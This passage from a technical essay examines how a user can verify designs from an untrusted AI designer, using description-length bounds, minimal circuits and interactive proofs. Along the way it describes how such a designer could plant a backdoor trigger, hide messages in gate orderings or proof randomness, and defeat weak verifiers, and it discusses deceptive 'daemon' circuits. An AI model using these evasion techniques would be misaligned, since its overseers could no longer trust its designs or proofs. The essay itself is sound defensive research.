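Suppose that a design d contains a hidden message m, and that an accomplice can get it out with some procedure e, such as "take every 500th bit". We can then write a program that prints m from the specification. It first runs the shortest program that turns s into d, and then applies e to the result. Its length is K(d|s) + K(e), plus a few bits to join the two parts. The shortest program that prints m from s can't be longer than this one, so

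K(m|s) ≤ K(d|s) + K(e) + c,

where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on the design or the message.

Suppose a million-bit design compresses to 2,000 bits given its specification, and a 10,000-bit message is incompressible even given that specification. The inequality then requires the procedure e to be at least about 8,000 bits long, whereas a rule like "take every 500th bit" needs perhaps a hundred. An accomplice with an 8,000-bit procedure already has most of the information in the message before he sees the design, so that information can't come from the design. This holds however the designer encodes the message, and the user doesn't need to know e.

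But 2,000 bits leave room for a 128-bit trigger. Suppose the program that prints a lock without the trigger takes 1,800 bits. Adding a line that treats k as another enrolled code takes 128 bits for k and perhaps 30 for the instruction, so a user who set a limit of 2,000 bits would accept both versions. To exclude k by size alone, the user would have to set the limit within about 150 bits of the minimum, which he usually can't find. The 2,000 bits could also hold 250 characters of plain text, enough for the kind of message to a later reader that Christiano worried about in 2010.

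The bound limits how much information a design can hide, but even a small amount can do a lot of harm. An instruction to erase a disk takes only a few words. If the designer and an accomplice have agreed on a list of 1,024 possible orders, ten bits are enough to pick one. The inequality still holds because the list counts as part of e, but it doesn't prevent the accomplice from receiving the order.

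Anything already in the specification also adds nothing to the measured complexity. A program that exactly follows the Dual_EC_DRBG standard needs almost no description beyond the standard, so it would pass this test even though it contains the suspicious constant Q.

The bound works better against the free choices in the first section, where a designer could send a message by swapping the inputs of 1,000 AND gates. If the designer always lists the lower-numbered wire first, the input order adds almost nothing to the description. If the designer uses the order to store 1,000 incompressible bits, the description grows by about 1,000 bits. A tight limit on description length therefore rules out nearly all the possible orderings, even though a proof of correctness would accept every one.

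### Why a user can certify only simplicity

The designer can supply the short description as a program p, so the user doesn't have to find it. The user runs p on s, with a time limit, and compares the output with d. If they match, K(d|s) is at most the length of p. Ordinary compression software also gives an upper bound, though usually a weaker one. Fewer than 2^2001 strings have a description of 2,000 bits or less, so a random million-bit string would pass with a probability of at most about 1 in 2^998,000.

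A design that a compressor can't shrink might contain a secret, or it might have a regularity that the compressor doesn't detect. For example, ordinary file compressors can't shrink the first million binary digits of π by any useful amount, although a short program computes them.

A better compressor would help in some cases, but no one can prove that a particular large design is complex. Chaitin (1974) showed in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* that for any formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system can't prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any particular string x.

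Suppose a program of 10,000 bits can list every proof in the system in turn. We extend it to stop at the first proof that some particular string has a complexity above 11,000, and to print that string. The extra instructions, including the number 11,000, take perhaps 200 bits. If such a proof existed, this program of 10,200 bits would print a string that no program of 11,000 bits or less can print. That is a contradiction, so the system contains no such proof.

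Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls this a complexity barrier and stresses that it is low, because a program that lists every proof from the usual axioms of mathematics probably fits in a few kilobytes. Nearly all million-bit strings are far more complex than that, but nobody will prove from those axioms that any particular string is. Adding axioms can raise the barrier but can't remove it.

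A designer can therefore prove that its design is simple, but nobody can prove that the design needs a description of, say, 500,000 bits. Needless complexity can sometimes be proved, though. If the delivered design came with a 50,000-bit description and someone else finds a valid design with a 2,000-bit description, the task did not require the other 48,000 bits. The extra bits may still serve a good purpose, such as speed or fault tolerance.

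### Finding the smallest circuit

Counting gates avoids Chaitin's barrier because there are only finitely many circuits below a given size. A computer could try them all, but that would take a long time. In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP), the solver receives a complete table of a function's outputs and must find the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. The lock's table would have 2^128 rows, too many to write down, but MCSP also seems to be hard for tables of manageable size.

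Carmosino, Dang and Jackman explain in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that the difficulty of the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is still an open question after nearly fifty years. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves MCSP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard. If it is, a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check.

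Researchers have proved NP-hardness for two close relatives of the problem: the version with don't-care inputs, where the table leaves some outputs open, and the version for circuits with several outputs, which covers most real chips. *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) proves the second result using a randomized conversion between problems. It also gives a reason not to estimate the size of a chip by adding up the smallest circuit for each output. When a circuit multiplies two n × n matrices of bits, each of the n² outputs needs at least on the order of n gates, so the sum is at least on the order of n³. Much smaller circuits exist because the outputs can share intermediate results. A dishonest designer could use this sharing to save gates, then use the saved gates for something else without exceeding the estimate.

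These results concern the hardest cases. Chip-design software routinely shrinks ordinary circuits, but it doesn't guarantee that no smaller circuit exists. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of n inputs need on the order of 2^n/n gates, which for 128 inputs is more than 10^36. Yet for specific functions whose answers are easy to check, the best proven lower bound is about five gates per input. A designer who adds 256 gates to a million-gate circuit can therefore safely claim that the task required them.

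Parity is one of a few exceptions. A parity circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and Carmosino and colleagues cite a proof that the smallest one for n inputs has exactly 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates, not counting inverters. A user could therefore reject a 128-input parity circuit with more than 381 such gates. This is possible because parity is unusually simple and mathematicians have studied it closely.

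### Fast compression and one-way functions

Another way around Chaitin's barrier is to limit running time. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints an n-bit string x within t(n) steps. A computer can find K^t(x) by running programs for t(n) steps each, from shortest to longest, until one prints x, but the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) shows that whether a fast algorithm can find K^t for nearly all strings determines whether one-way functions, on which much of cryptography depends, exist.

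They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average", meaning there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, for any fixed ε > 0.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. This is easy to compute, but inverting it requires finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string. Anyone who could nearly always do that could compute K^t for most random strings by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ... until the inversion succeeded. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be at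 least slightly hard to invert, and a known construction turns any such function into a one-way function.

The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which can be built from one-way functions. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Its output always has a short description, the generator plus the seed, while a random string almost never has one. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore distinguish the two and break the generator.

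An algorithm that is right for most strings might fail on exactly the pseudorandom ones, because they are rare. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm with few errors can't be wrong about nearly all of those outputs.

A user who runs a compressor on a design faces the same difficulty. Guessing that an n-bit string has complexity n is nearly right for almost every string, so the hard part is spotting the rare strings with much shorter descriptions. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm even slightly better than this guess could break one-way functions. A designer can take a 256-bit key, stretch it to a million bits and use those bits as constants in a program. The constants would look incompressible to any practical compressor,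 although they can be described in a few thousand bits at most.

If a fast and accurate complexity meter existed, the designer could not hide the lock's trigger with a one-way function, the method described in the second section. But secure digital signatures and secure encryption with short keys would also be impossible.

Liu and Pass's theorem is about strings picked uniformly at random, and designs aren't random strings. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists later work closer to the case of designs. One result links one-way functions to the difficulty of approximating Kolmogorov complexity for strings produced by some efficient sampling program.

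Another result it cites, by Longpré and Mocas, matters when measuring a design piece by piece. With unlimited time, the description length of a pair (x, y) equals that of x plus that of y given x, up to a small term, and the order of the two doesn't matter. Under a time limit, this rule fails if one-way functions exist. Let x be n random bits and let y = f(x), where f is a very strong one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings. A program that contains x can compute y, so the pair takes about n bits. But y alone also takes about n bits, and x given y takes close to n more, because no fast program recovers x from y. A user who sets a size limit by adding the length of y to that of x given y would allow about twice what an honest design needs.

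Chaitin's barrier applies to proofs, while Liu and Pass's result applies to fast algorithms. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) discusses a proposed common explanation for both kinds of limit, but acknowledges that no theorem yet transfers results from one kind to the other.

### A claimed limit on verifying complex behavior

In the April preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from Chaitin's argument, namely that no fixed formal verifier can certify all safe behavior above a certain complexity, however much computing power is available. If this were right, it would undermine most of the second section.

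Hasan encodes one action of an AI system as a string x that contains an input z (such as a traffic scene), an output y (such as a decision to brake) and a policy Π (such as a minimum stopping distance). The statement P(x) means that y satisfies Π on the input z. He assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings are compliant. It follows that some compliant strings are highly complex, because there aren't enough short programs to describe them all. His main theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form

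P(x) and K(x) > n.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy P(x), which could be replaced with "2 + 2 = 4". A proof of "A and B" also proves B, and Chaitin had already shown that K(x) > n cannot be proved for large n.

Hasan then concludes that the verifier can't prove P(x) for some complex compliant cases, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that a car must not exceed 50 km/h, and x consists of a million random bits of sensor noise as input and a speed of 40 km/h as output. The complexity of x is about a million bits, but the proof that 40 is less than 50 takes one line. If a program can decide whether an action complies with the policy, a record of that program's run on x serves as a proof of P(x), however complex x is. Some policies are undecidable, such as "this program never stops", and for those a fixed proof system can't prove some true cases. That limit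 follows from Turing's and Gödel's results and doesn't depend on K(x) being high.

As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof π of P(x) to each output, much as in Necula's proof-carrying code. This is good advice, provided that π is a proof in a fixed formal system that a fixed checker accepts. If the broader conclusion were true, many complex but safe outputs would have no such proof. The remedy works because the theorem rules out only proofs of the joint statement that an output is both complex and safe. A user may well be able to prove that a million-bit design is safe without being able to prove that it is highly complex.

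### Whether the smallest valid design is safe

If hidden functions take up space, the user could try asking for the smallest design that does the job. Christiano raised a version of this idea in *Open question* (2018), asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behavior, could be what he calls a daemon. A daemon has its own goals and happens to be motivated to solve the problem, perhaps because only good solvers survive, but it may stop cooperating under other conditions.

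Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon. A daemon has to compute whether to predict well, and while it is cooperating the answer is always yes. A circuit with "yes" built in would make the same predictions with fewer gates and could never stop cooperating. He also argued that some part of the daemon must solve the problem itself, so a smaller circuit that does only this should exist inside it.

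The same reasoning applies to some planted functions. In Fern's small example from the second section, a two-bit control signal selects the data, the data XOR the key, or the inverted data, and the specification leaves the output open when both control bits are 1. With c1 and c0 as the two control bits, three gates per output bit are enough:

output = data XOR ((key AND c0) OR c1).

For the unspecified control value, this gives the inverted data. A version that outputs the key for that value needs more gates, so a user who insisted on the smallest circuit would exclude that Trojan without having anticipated it.

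A general proof is hard to find, partly because a daemon could be an obfuscated program, written so that nobody can disentangle its parts. There would then be no efficient way to turn the daemon into the smaller circuit, though that circuit might still exist.

Christiano's question is about the fewest gates, which roughly means the least computation, not the shortest description. He was already fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that favours short programs however long they run. Evan Hubinger explains why in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a 2019 post based on research he did at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. A very short program can consist of a simple goal and a powerful search for ways to achieve it. Most simple goals aren't the user's, but many programs of this kind would still do well on the user's task in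 order to be selected. A low K(d|s), which is what a compressor certifies, therefore doesn't protect against a design that plans against its user.

Readers soon proposed counterexamples for small circuits too, including one based on human evolution. A circuit that has to leave as many descendants as a human could work out from that goal what to eat and whom to befriend, but simply wanting tasty food and friends would take less computation. In a new environment, a circuit with these desires would keep them even if they no longer led to more descendants. Christiano agreed that this was important, and replied that his argument plausibly covers only systems that do the task as a means to some other goal. He thought wider testing was a more promising way to address goals that fit only the old conditions.

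In another counterexample, the task is to predict the moves of a hostile opponent, so the smallest circuit contains a model of a hostile agent. Christiano replied that a sensible version of the claim has to exclude problems that already contain such an agent, though he had no precise way to state this exclusion.

Hubinger's own argument is more general. For a task like "classify this image, given these training examples", the smallest circuit may be one that runs a learning algorithm on the examples. In searching for a model that fits, that algorithm may favour short programs over small circuits, so the model it finds could be deceptive in the way that short programs can be. Hubinger then combines many such tasks into one large task, whose smallest circuit is the learning circuit. On at least one of the smaller tasks, this circuit produces a deceptive model. This is possible because the learning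 circuit, although as small as possible itself, need not search for the smallest models.

The argument rests almost entirely on two assumptions: that learning is the most economical way to solve some set of tasks, and that it yields a deceptive model on at least one of them. A commenter pointed out that the formal proof uses no property of deception or learning. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves.

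Another commenter disputed the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution, but that a direct solution might be smaller if anyone could find it. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. He would be surprised, for instance, if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table would do worse than learning, but still expected a set of very good rules of thumb to do better.

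In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He kept some hope for the general approach, because the unsafe step in the argument is the inner search for a model, and the search for a small outer circuit may be harmless. If the people who judge a system's forecasts know why economical models are safer, they will trust forecasts from such models more, which could push the system to use the safer search internally too. He was unsure whether that would work.

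A user with a hostile designer usually can't check that a circuit is the smallest possible, and even if he can, many circuits may be equally small. Every smallest parity circuit is a tree of two-input XOR blocks, and the tree can have any shape. For 128 inputs there are more than 2^242 shapes, so a designer whose circuit is provably as small as possible can still encode 30 characters of text in its shape. A limit on the number of gates can't exclude these messages, though a limit on description length could exclude most of them. Otherwise the user needs a rule that picks one of the equally small designs, such as taking the first in a fixed order.

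### What shrinking a design removes

Demanding the smallest design can also make things worse. If the specification is "the door opens for every code on the list", the smallest valid circuit has no gates. Its output is always 1, so the door opens for everybody, which is much less safe than the AI's backdoored lock, which opens for only one extra code.

Deleting a safety check makes almost any design shorter. The smallest valid design therefore won't include the guard that stops `rm` from deleting the current directory, or the fire release on a door, unless the specification requires it. It also won't include safeguards for inputs that the specification leaves out. If the specification of an insulin pump covers only plausible sensor readings, the smallest circuit will have no part that recognises a broken sensor, and it will respond to a nonsensical reading with whatever dose takes the fewest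 gates.

A backup copy of a circuit doubles the number of gates but adds very little to the length of the description, because "build this twice" is a short instruction. A user who wants redundancy should therefore limit the description length rather than the gate count.

Neither limit preserves the defences against leaks described in the third section. A lock that stops at the first wrong byte does less work on average than one that always compares all 16, so a search for the fastest lock would select the one that a thief can crack by timing its responses. Masking needs extra gates and a supply of random bits, and a minimiser that checks only whether the outputs are correct would remove it. Before asking for a small design, the user has to write all such protections into the specification, including those that a competent engineer would add unasked.

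## Interactive proofs for claims too large to check directly

A proof that the door lock has no backdoor has to cover all 2^128 codes, and even a correct proof may be too long for the user to check. A solver's certificate that no input satisfies a formula can take up hundreds of gigabytes, or in extreme cases hundreds of terabytes, as Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) report in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*.

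Some certificates are long only because of their format. Resolution, the method behind the two-step certificate in the fourth section, needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes, though a person sees this at once. But a better format probably wouldn't make every certificate short. If every true claim of the form "no bad input exists" had a short written proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most researchers believe they aren't.

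An interactive proof replaces the written proof with questions and answers. The verifier is weak but trusted and makes random choices, while the prover may be arbitrarily powerful and dishonest. For the lock, the verifier is a small program the user trusts, and the prover is the AI system that designed the circuit. The exchange must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. The largest such probability, ε, is called the soundness error. The verifier can reduce this to ε^k by repeating the exchange k times with fresh random numbers and accepting the claim only if every run succeeds.

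The verifier's random choices are essential because a prover who could predict every question could write down the entire conversation in advance. That transcript would be a short written proof, which these claims probably don't have.

### Questioning a prover about one bad input

The basic tool is the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. Suppose a circuit has three input bits and misbehaves only when they are 1, 1 and 0. To turn this into arithmetic, we write "and" as multiplication and "not x" as 1 − x. The function

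g(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2·(1 − x3)

is then 1 for the bad input and 0 for the other seven. Adding up g over all eight inputs gives the number of bad inputs, which is 1. The prover claims it is 0.

The formula also works for numbers other than 0 and 1. The two parties calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, the remainders 0 to 100 form a field, in which the usual rules of algebra hold.

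In the first round, the prover keeps the first input as a variable X, adds up g over the four settings of the other two inputs, and sends the result as a polynomial. Only x2 = 1, x3 = 0 contributes to the sum, so the honest message is X. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at 0 and 1 and checks that the two values add up to the claimed total. Here they add up to 0 + 1 = 1, but the prover claimed 0, so the verifier would detect the false claim if the prover sent the honest message.

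The prover therefore must send a different polynomial. The verifier accepts only polynomials of the form aX + b, because X appears in g only to the first power. For example, 1 − 2X passes the check, since its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and −1. It differs from the honest message by 1 − 3X, which is 0 modulo 101 only at X = 34. In general, two different linear polynomials agree at no more than one point.

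The verifier now picks r1 at random from the 101 possible values and substitutes it for X. With probability at most 1/101, the false message agrees with the true one at r1, in which case the prover can be honest from then on. Otherwise the prover has to defend a new false claim about the two remaining inputs. The second and third rounds work the same way. At the end, the verifier calculates g(r1, r2, r3) and compares it with the value the prover's last message gives.

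The simplest way to cheat is to send the polynomial 0 every time. It always passes the addition check. Here is one such run, in which the verifier picks 7, 20 and 50:

| Round | Honest message | Message sent | Random number | Value claimed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 7X | 0 | 20 | 0 | 39 |
| 3 | 39 − 39X | 0 | 50 | 0 | 8 |

The verifier calculates g(7, 20, 50) = 8, which isn't 0, and rejects the claim.

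This deception succeeds only if r1 = 0, r2 = 0 or r3 = 1, which is true of 30,301 of the 1,030,301 possible triples, or 2.94 percent. No other strategy does better, because the prover's chance of escaping detection in each round is at most 1/101. Adding the chances for the three rounds gives an upper bound of 3/101, or 2.97 percent. Katz proves in his lecture *ZK Proofs* that, in general, the soundness error is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in its variables, divided by the size of the field. In a field of about 2^61 elements, the bound for this circuit falls to 3/2^61, or about 1.3 × 10^-18, and the numbers still fit in a 64-bit word.

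These checks work only if the prover doesn't know the random numbers in advance. A prover who knew that r1 would be 34 could send 1 − 2X, answer honestly afterwards, and pass every check. A user would have no protection if they let the untrusted AI system supply the random-number generator, or if they used Dual_EC_DRBG while the prover knew its trapdoor.

### What changes with a real circuit

For this g, the verifier could have skipped the prover and evaluated the formula at a single random triple, because a polynomial this simple would be 0 everywhere if no bad input existed. This shortcut fails for a real circuit's formula, where inputs usually appear many times. For example, x·(1 − x) is 0 for both values of a bit, so there is no bad input, but it is −2 at x = 2.

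Repeated inputs also raise the polynomial's degree, which can grow exponentially with the circuit's depth. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the parties can lower the degree by replacing x² with x without changing the polynomial's value on any input of 0s and 1s. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023), they do this after every gate with two inputs, and the verifier questions the prover about each replacement.

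A hostile designer can exploit counting modulo a prime. With three input bits there can be at most eight bad inputs, so a count of 0 modulo 101 means that there are none. But the lock has 2^128 inputs. If the parties count modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the designer can build a lock that opens for exactly 2^61 − 1 extra codes, which are all but one of the codes that begin with a certain 67 bits. A random test would hit one of them with a probability of less than 1 in 10^20. The prover's claim of 0 would be true modulo the prime, so the verifier would accept it.

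One solution is to use a field with more elements than there are possible inputs. Couillard and colleagues also describe, but hadn't implemented, a method in which the prover states the exact count before the verifier chooses the field at random. The parties can also avoid counting by combining the circuit's values with "or" instead of adding them. In arithmetic, "u or v" is u + v − u·v, which stays 0 or 1 however many bad inputs there are.

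### Plans in a world with known rules

In 1992 Adi Shamir extended the sumcheck idea to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if it takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes claims such as "no bad input exists" and "I have a move so that, whatever my opponent does, I have a reply that wins".

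A small game shows how such a claim becomes arithmetic. The user picks a, which is 0 or 1, an opponent then picks b, and win(a, b) is 1 if the user wins. The claim that the user has a winning move is true exactly when

(win(0,0)·win(0,1)) or (win(1,0)·win(1,1))

equals 1. The products are there because the user's move must succeed against both replies, while "or" is enough for the user's own choice. If each side makes 40 moves with two options each time, there are 2^80 lines of play, far too many to read. The verifier can still question a prover about the formula, which only has to describe the starting position, the legal moves and the condition for winning.

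Wäldchen's *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans* proposes using interactive proofs to check the plans of a powerful and possibly hostile AI. A neural network would learn both to play a game such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four or Hex and to answer the verifier's questions about whether a position is still winnable. The check that these answers are consistent resembles the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to relate the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow it. The requirement can be a win or a minimum total reward over the entire game.

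The proposal outlines a project and reports no experiments. The network would have to learn exact arithmetic with polynomials, and Wäldchen considers three ways to achieve this but is satisfied with none. The proposal also leaves open how to handle games of chance and a network that sometimes makes mistakes, where a single wrong coefficient would normally make the verifier reject a good plan.

Wäldchen assumes that the user knows exactly how the environment works and cares about the result only up to a fixed time T. Both assumptions are hard to meet for real plans. A proof for T = 100 would still be valid if the plan met its goal at step 100 and did its damage at step 101. The AI may also know something about the world that the user's rules leave out. Some other proposals let the prover appeal to human judgement where nobody can write down the rules.

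A proof that a winning plan exists does not show that the proposed plan wins. To prove that it does, the user has to write the proposed plan into the formula as a fixed rule for choosing moves, so that only the opponent's moves can vary.

### Proving one answer instead of all of them

Shamir's theorem limits the verifier's work but not the prover's. In the classic protocols, the honest prover goes through the circuit's full table of outputs, which for the lock has 2^128 rows. Some provers are much faster on particular circuits, but probably none is fast on all of them. Czerner and colleagues point out that if a prover were fast on every true claim of the form "no bad input exists", a fast randomized algorithm could solve every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists. A very capable AI would face the same limit, so its failure to prove that a circuit is clean is only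 weak evidence of a backdoor.

A claim about a single answer, such as "this circuit returns 0 for this card", is much easier to prove. The prover only has to run the circuit once and do some extra work. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper from 2008, gave the first general interactive proof of this kind with an efficient prover. In earlier protocols, the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for easy computations. For a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of n bits, the prover's time is polynomial in S, while the verifier needs about

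n · poly(d, log S)

steps. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, uses that name because both sides are efficient, with a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

The proof works backwards through the circuit, starting with a claim about the outputs. Each round of sumcheck reduces the current claim to one about the preceding layer of gates, until the claim is about the inputs, which the verifier knows. The savings are largest for wide, shallow circuits, because the verifier's work grows with the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the number of gates. The verifier also needs a short description of how the gates are connected. For an irregular circuit, somebody has to prepare this description in advance, which takes more work than running the circuit itself.

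Such a proof can catch a hardware Trojan without anyone having to find its trigger. Suppose the user has a correct description of the lock's circuit, but the manufacturer has added gates that open the door for k. The added gates have no effect until somebody presents k, when the chip outputs "open". That output is wrong for the circuit the user described, so the chip can't prove it correct and the verifier keeps the door shut.

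This works only if the description is right. If the AI system put k into the design, "open" is the correct answer for that design, and the chip can prove it. Similarly, a proof can show that a learned model produced an answer, but it doesn't show whether the input triggered a backdoor in the model.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of proof to custom chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a buyer may not trust any of them but may trust a local factory whose technology is decades old. In the paper's system, Zebra, a fast, untrusted chip does the computation and proves to a slow, trusted chip that each answer is correct. This is worthwhile only if the two chips together cost less to run than a trusted chip that does the whole computation.

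In earlier systems, proving took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and usually more than 10 million times. But older chips use much more energy per operation. One field multiplication takes 220 nanojoules on a chip with 350-nanometre features and 0.21 nanojoules on one with 45-nanometre features, about a thousandth as much. Wahby and colleagues paired a trusted 350-nanometre chip with an untrusted 7-nanometre one, where the gap is even larger.

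Zebra performed about as well as the trusted chip alone on number-theoretic transforms, a relative of the Fourier transform, of about 1,000 points, and two to three times better on larger ones. It was also about twice as good as the trusted chip at an elliptic-curve operation when it ran several hundred in parallel. For a transform of 8,192 points, the slow verifier used about 99 percent of the energy. These figures come from simulations and a cost model, because nobody manufactured the chips.

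The soundness error is at most

(log |y| + 5·d·log G) / |F|,

where |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of gates in a layer and |F| the size of the field (the logarithms are to base 2). With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, as many outputs, and a field of about 2^61 elements, this is about 6 × 10^-16. The bound holds however much computing power the untrusted chip has.

Zebra is worth using only when the two chips are more than a decade apart in technology and the computation consists of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications in a field. Ordinary programs, and circuits that work on single bits, run so efficiently on a normal chip that checking a proof would take more work than running them. The lock is a circuit that works on single bits, so a user would do better to have the trusted factory make it.

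The verifier also needs fresh secret data for every run, which somebody has to prepare beforehand. At 10,000 runs a second and 10,000 bytes per run, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. Many verifiers share the data to spread the work of preparing it, which creates a possible hidden channel. A malicious chip could fail on purpose at times that depend on the questions it has received. If operators responded to the failures in a way that affected other chips, the response could reveal something to those chips about the questions they will receive. Once a verifier rejects an answer, operators therefore have to treat the data it has read as public.

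Wahby and colleagues assume that the untrusted chip can communicate only with the verifier, and they leave side channels to other work. A chip that proves all its answers are correct could still leak a key through its power use.

### Provers that avoid the full table

To show that a design has no bad input, the prover needs a method that uses the circuit's structure. Couillard and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which test one input bit at a time and store identical parts only once. The diagram for g first tests x1. If x1 is 0, the output is 0, and otherwise the diagram tests x2 and then x3. It contains three tests, whereas a table would have eight rows. The diagram for a circuit that recognises the code k contains 128 tests instead of 2^128 rows, and the diagram for a list of 150 codes contains at most 19,200 tests.

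These diagrams suit interactive proofs because each one is also a polynomial. If a node asks about x, leads to u when x is 0 and leads to v when x is 1, its polynomial is

(1 − x)·u + x·v.

Applying this to the three nodes for g gives x1·x2·(1 − x3) again. The prover can therefore answer the verifier's questions from the diagrams it has already built to solve the problem.

Couillard and colleagues tested their program, blic, on 172 logical formulas from a solver competition. With a limit of ten minutes per formula, it solved 96, while three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87. The prover was about 2.8 times slower when it took part in the proof than when it only built the diagrams. The soundness error was at most about 1 in 800 million, and repeating the exchange once would reduce that to about 1 in 6 × 10^17.

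They also tried formulas that describe a domino-placing game, which is close to what Wäldchen has in mind, although the prover here is an ordinary program and not a neural network. For one formula of the largest size they tried, the table compares blic with PGBDDQ, a solver that also uses decision diagrams but writes its proofs out in full.

| | blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Solving and proving | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
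| Data sent to the checker | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Checking | 1 second | 86 minutes |

Some of the difference in time comes from the programming language, because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, which is slow.

A hostile designer can easily defeat this prover. Diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, and a trigger hidden behind a one-way function would probably make the diagrams far too large to build. The prover then could not produce a proof, and the user should reject the design, just as when a solver runs out of time.

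Modern solvers that prove "no such input exists" don't use decision diagrams, so Czerner and colleagues looked for a protocol that works with resolution and found one for a version of the 1960 Davis–Putnam procedure. In their tests, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a program that checks the full written proof, and the prover was slower by a nearly constant factor. But today's solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, and the technique doesn't carry over to them, so the result has no practical use yet.

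The user also has to trust the verifier program. In blic, the protocol's code is about 400 lines long, short enough for a person to read. Proofs about the protocols themselves would also help, and the project *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean* is building them from small components that Lean can check.

### When the design must stay secret

A company may want to show a customer that its chip design has no backdoor without revealing the design. Ordinary sumcheck isn't suitable because the prover's answers reveal information about the design. In the three-bit example, the honest prover's first message, X, reveals that the bad input begins with a 1.

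A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. By definition, a fast program without access to the secret must be able to produce conversations that look just like the real ones, so the verifier can't have learned anything from the real conversation that this program couldn't have supplied. In practice, the company first commits to its design by sending a digest that hides the design but prevents the company from changing it later. It then proves that the design behind the digest meets the specification. To hide what the sumcheck answers would reveal, it can mix in a random polynomial that it has also committed to.

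Every claim in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that many claims about a secret can be proved with little more communication than the length of the secret. Couillard and colleagues say their protocol could in principle be made zero-knowledge, but they haven't tested whether it would still be practical. They also mention a 2022 method for proving in zero knowledge that no input satisfies a formula. Its verifier takes time polynomial in the length of the written proof, so the method doesn't help when that proof is exponentially long.

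Many practical zero-knowledge systems are arguments, not strict proofs, meaning they are sound only if the prover can't break the cryptography they rely on. Some are convenient because they need only one short message that anybody can check. But a user who assumes the designer is far more capable than the checker has a reason to prefer protocols such as sumcheck, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

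Zero knowledge also gives a hostile prover more room to send hidden messages. The prover in a zero-knowledge proof has to make random choices, and it can hide a message in them much as a signer can in a digital signature. In ordinary sumcheck, the claim and the verifier's random numbers determine every honest answer. A prover that changes an answer to encode a message will almost certainly fail a later check, so it can choose only whether and when to answer. This makes protocols like sumcheck attractive for an oracle that is allowed only one possible answer.

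Secrecy also makes a weak specification more dangerous. If the specification says only that the door opens for every code on the list, the company can give a valid zero-knowledge proof for the lock that also opens for k. A customer who had the circuit could search it for rarely used gates and might find the ones that recognise k. The customer can't do this search with only the sealed digest. They also need separate evidence that the delivered chip matches the design behind the digest.

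## Removing the designer's freedom to choose among valid designs

Interactive proofs can convince a user that a design meets its specification even when a written proof would be too long to read, but they don't control which valid design the user gets. A hostile designer can pick the valid design that best serves its own aims and then truthfully prove that it meets the specification.

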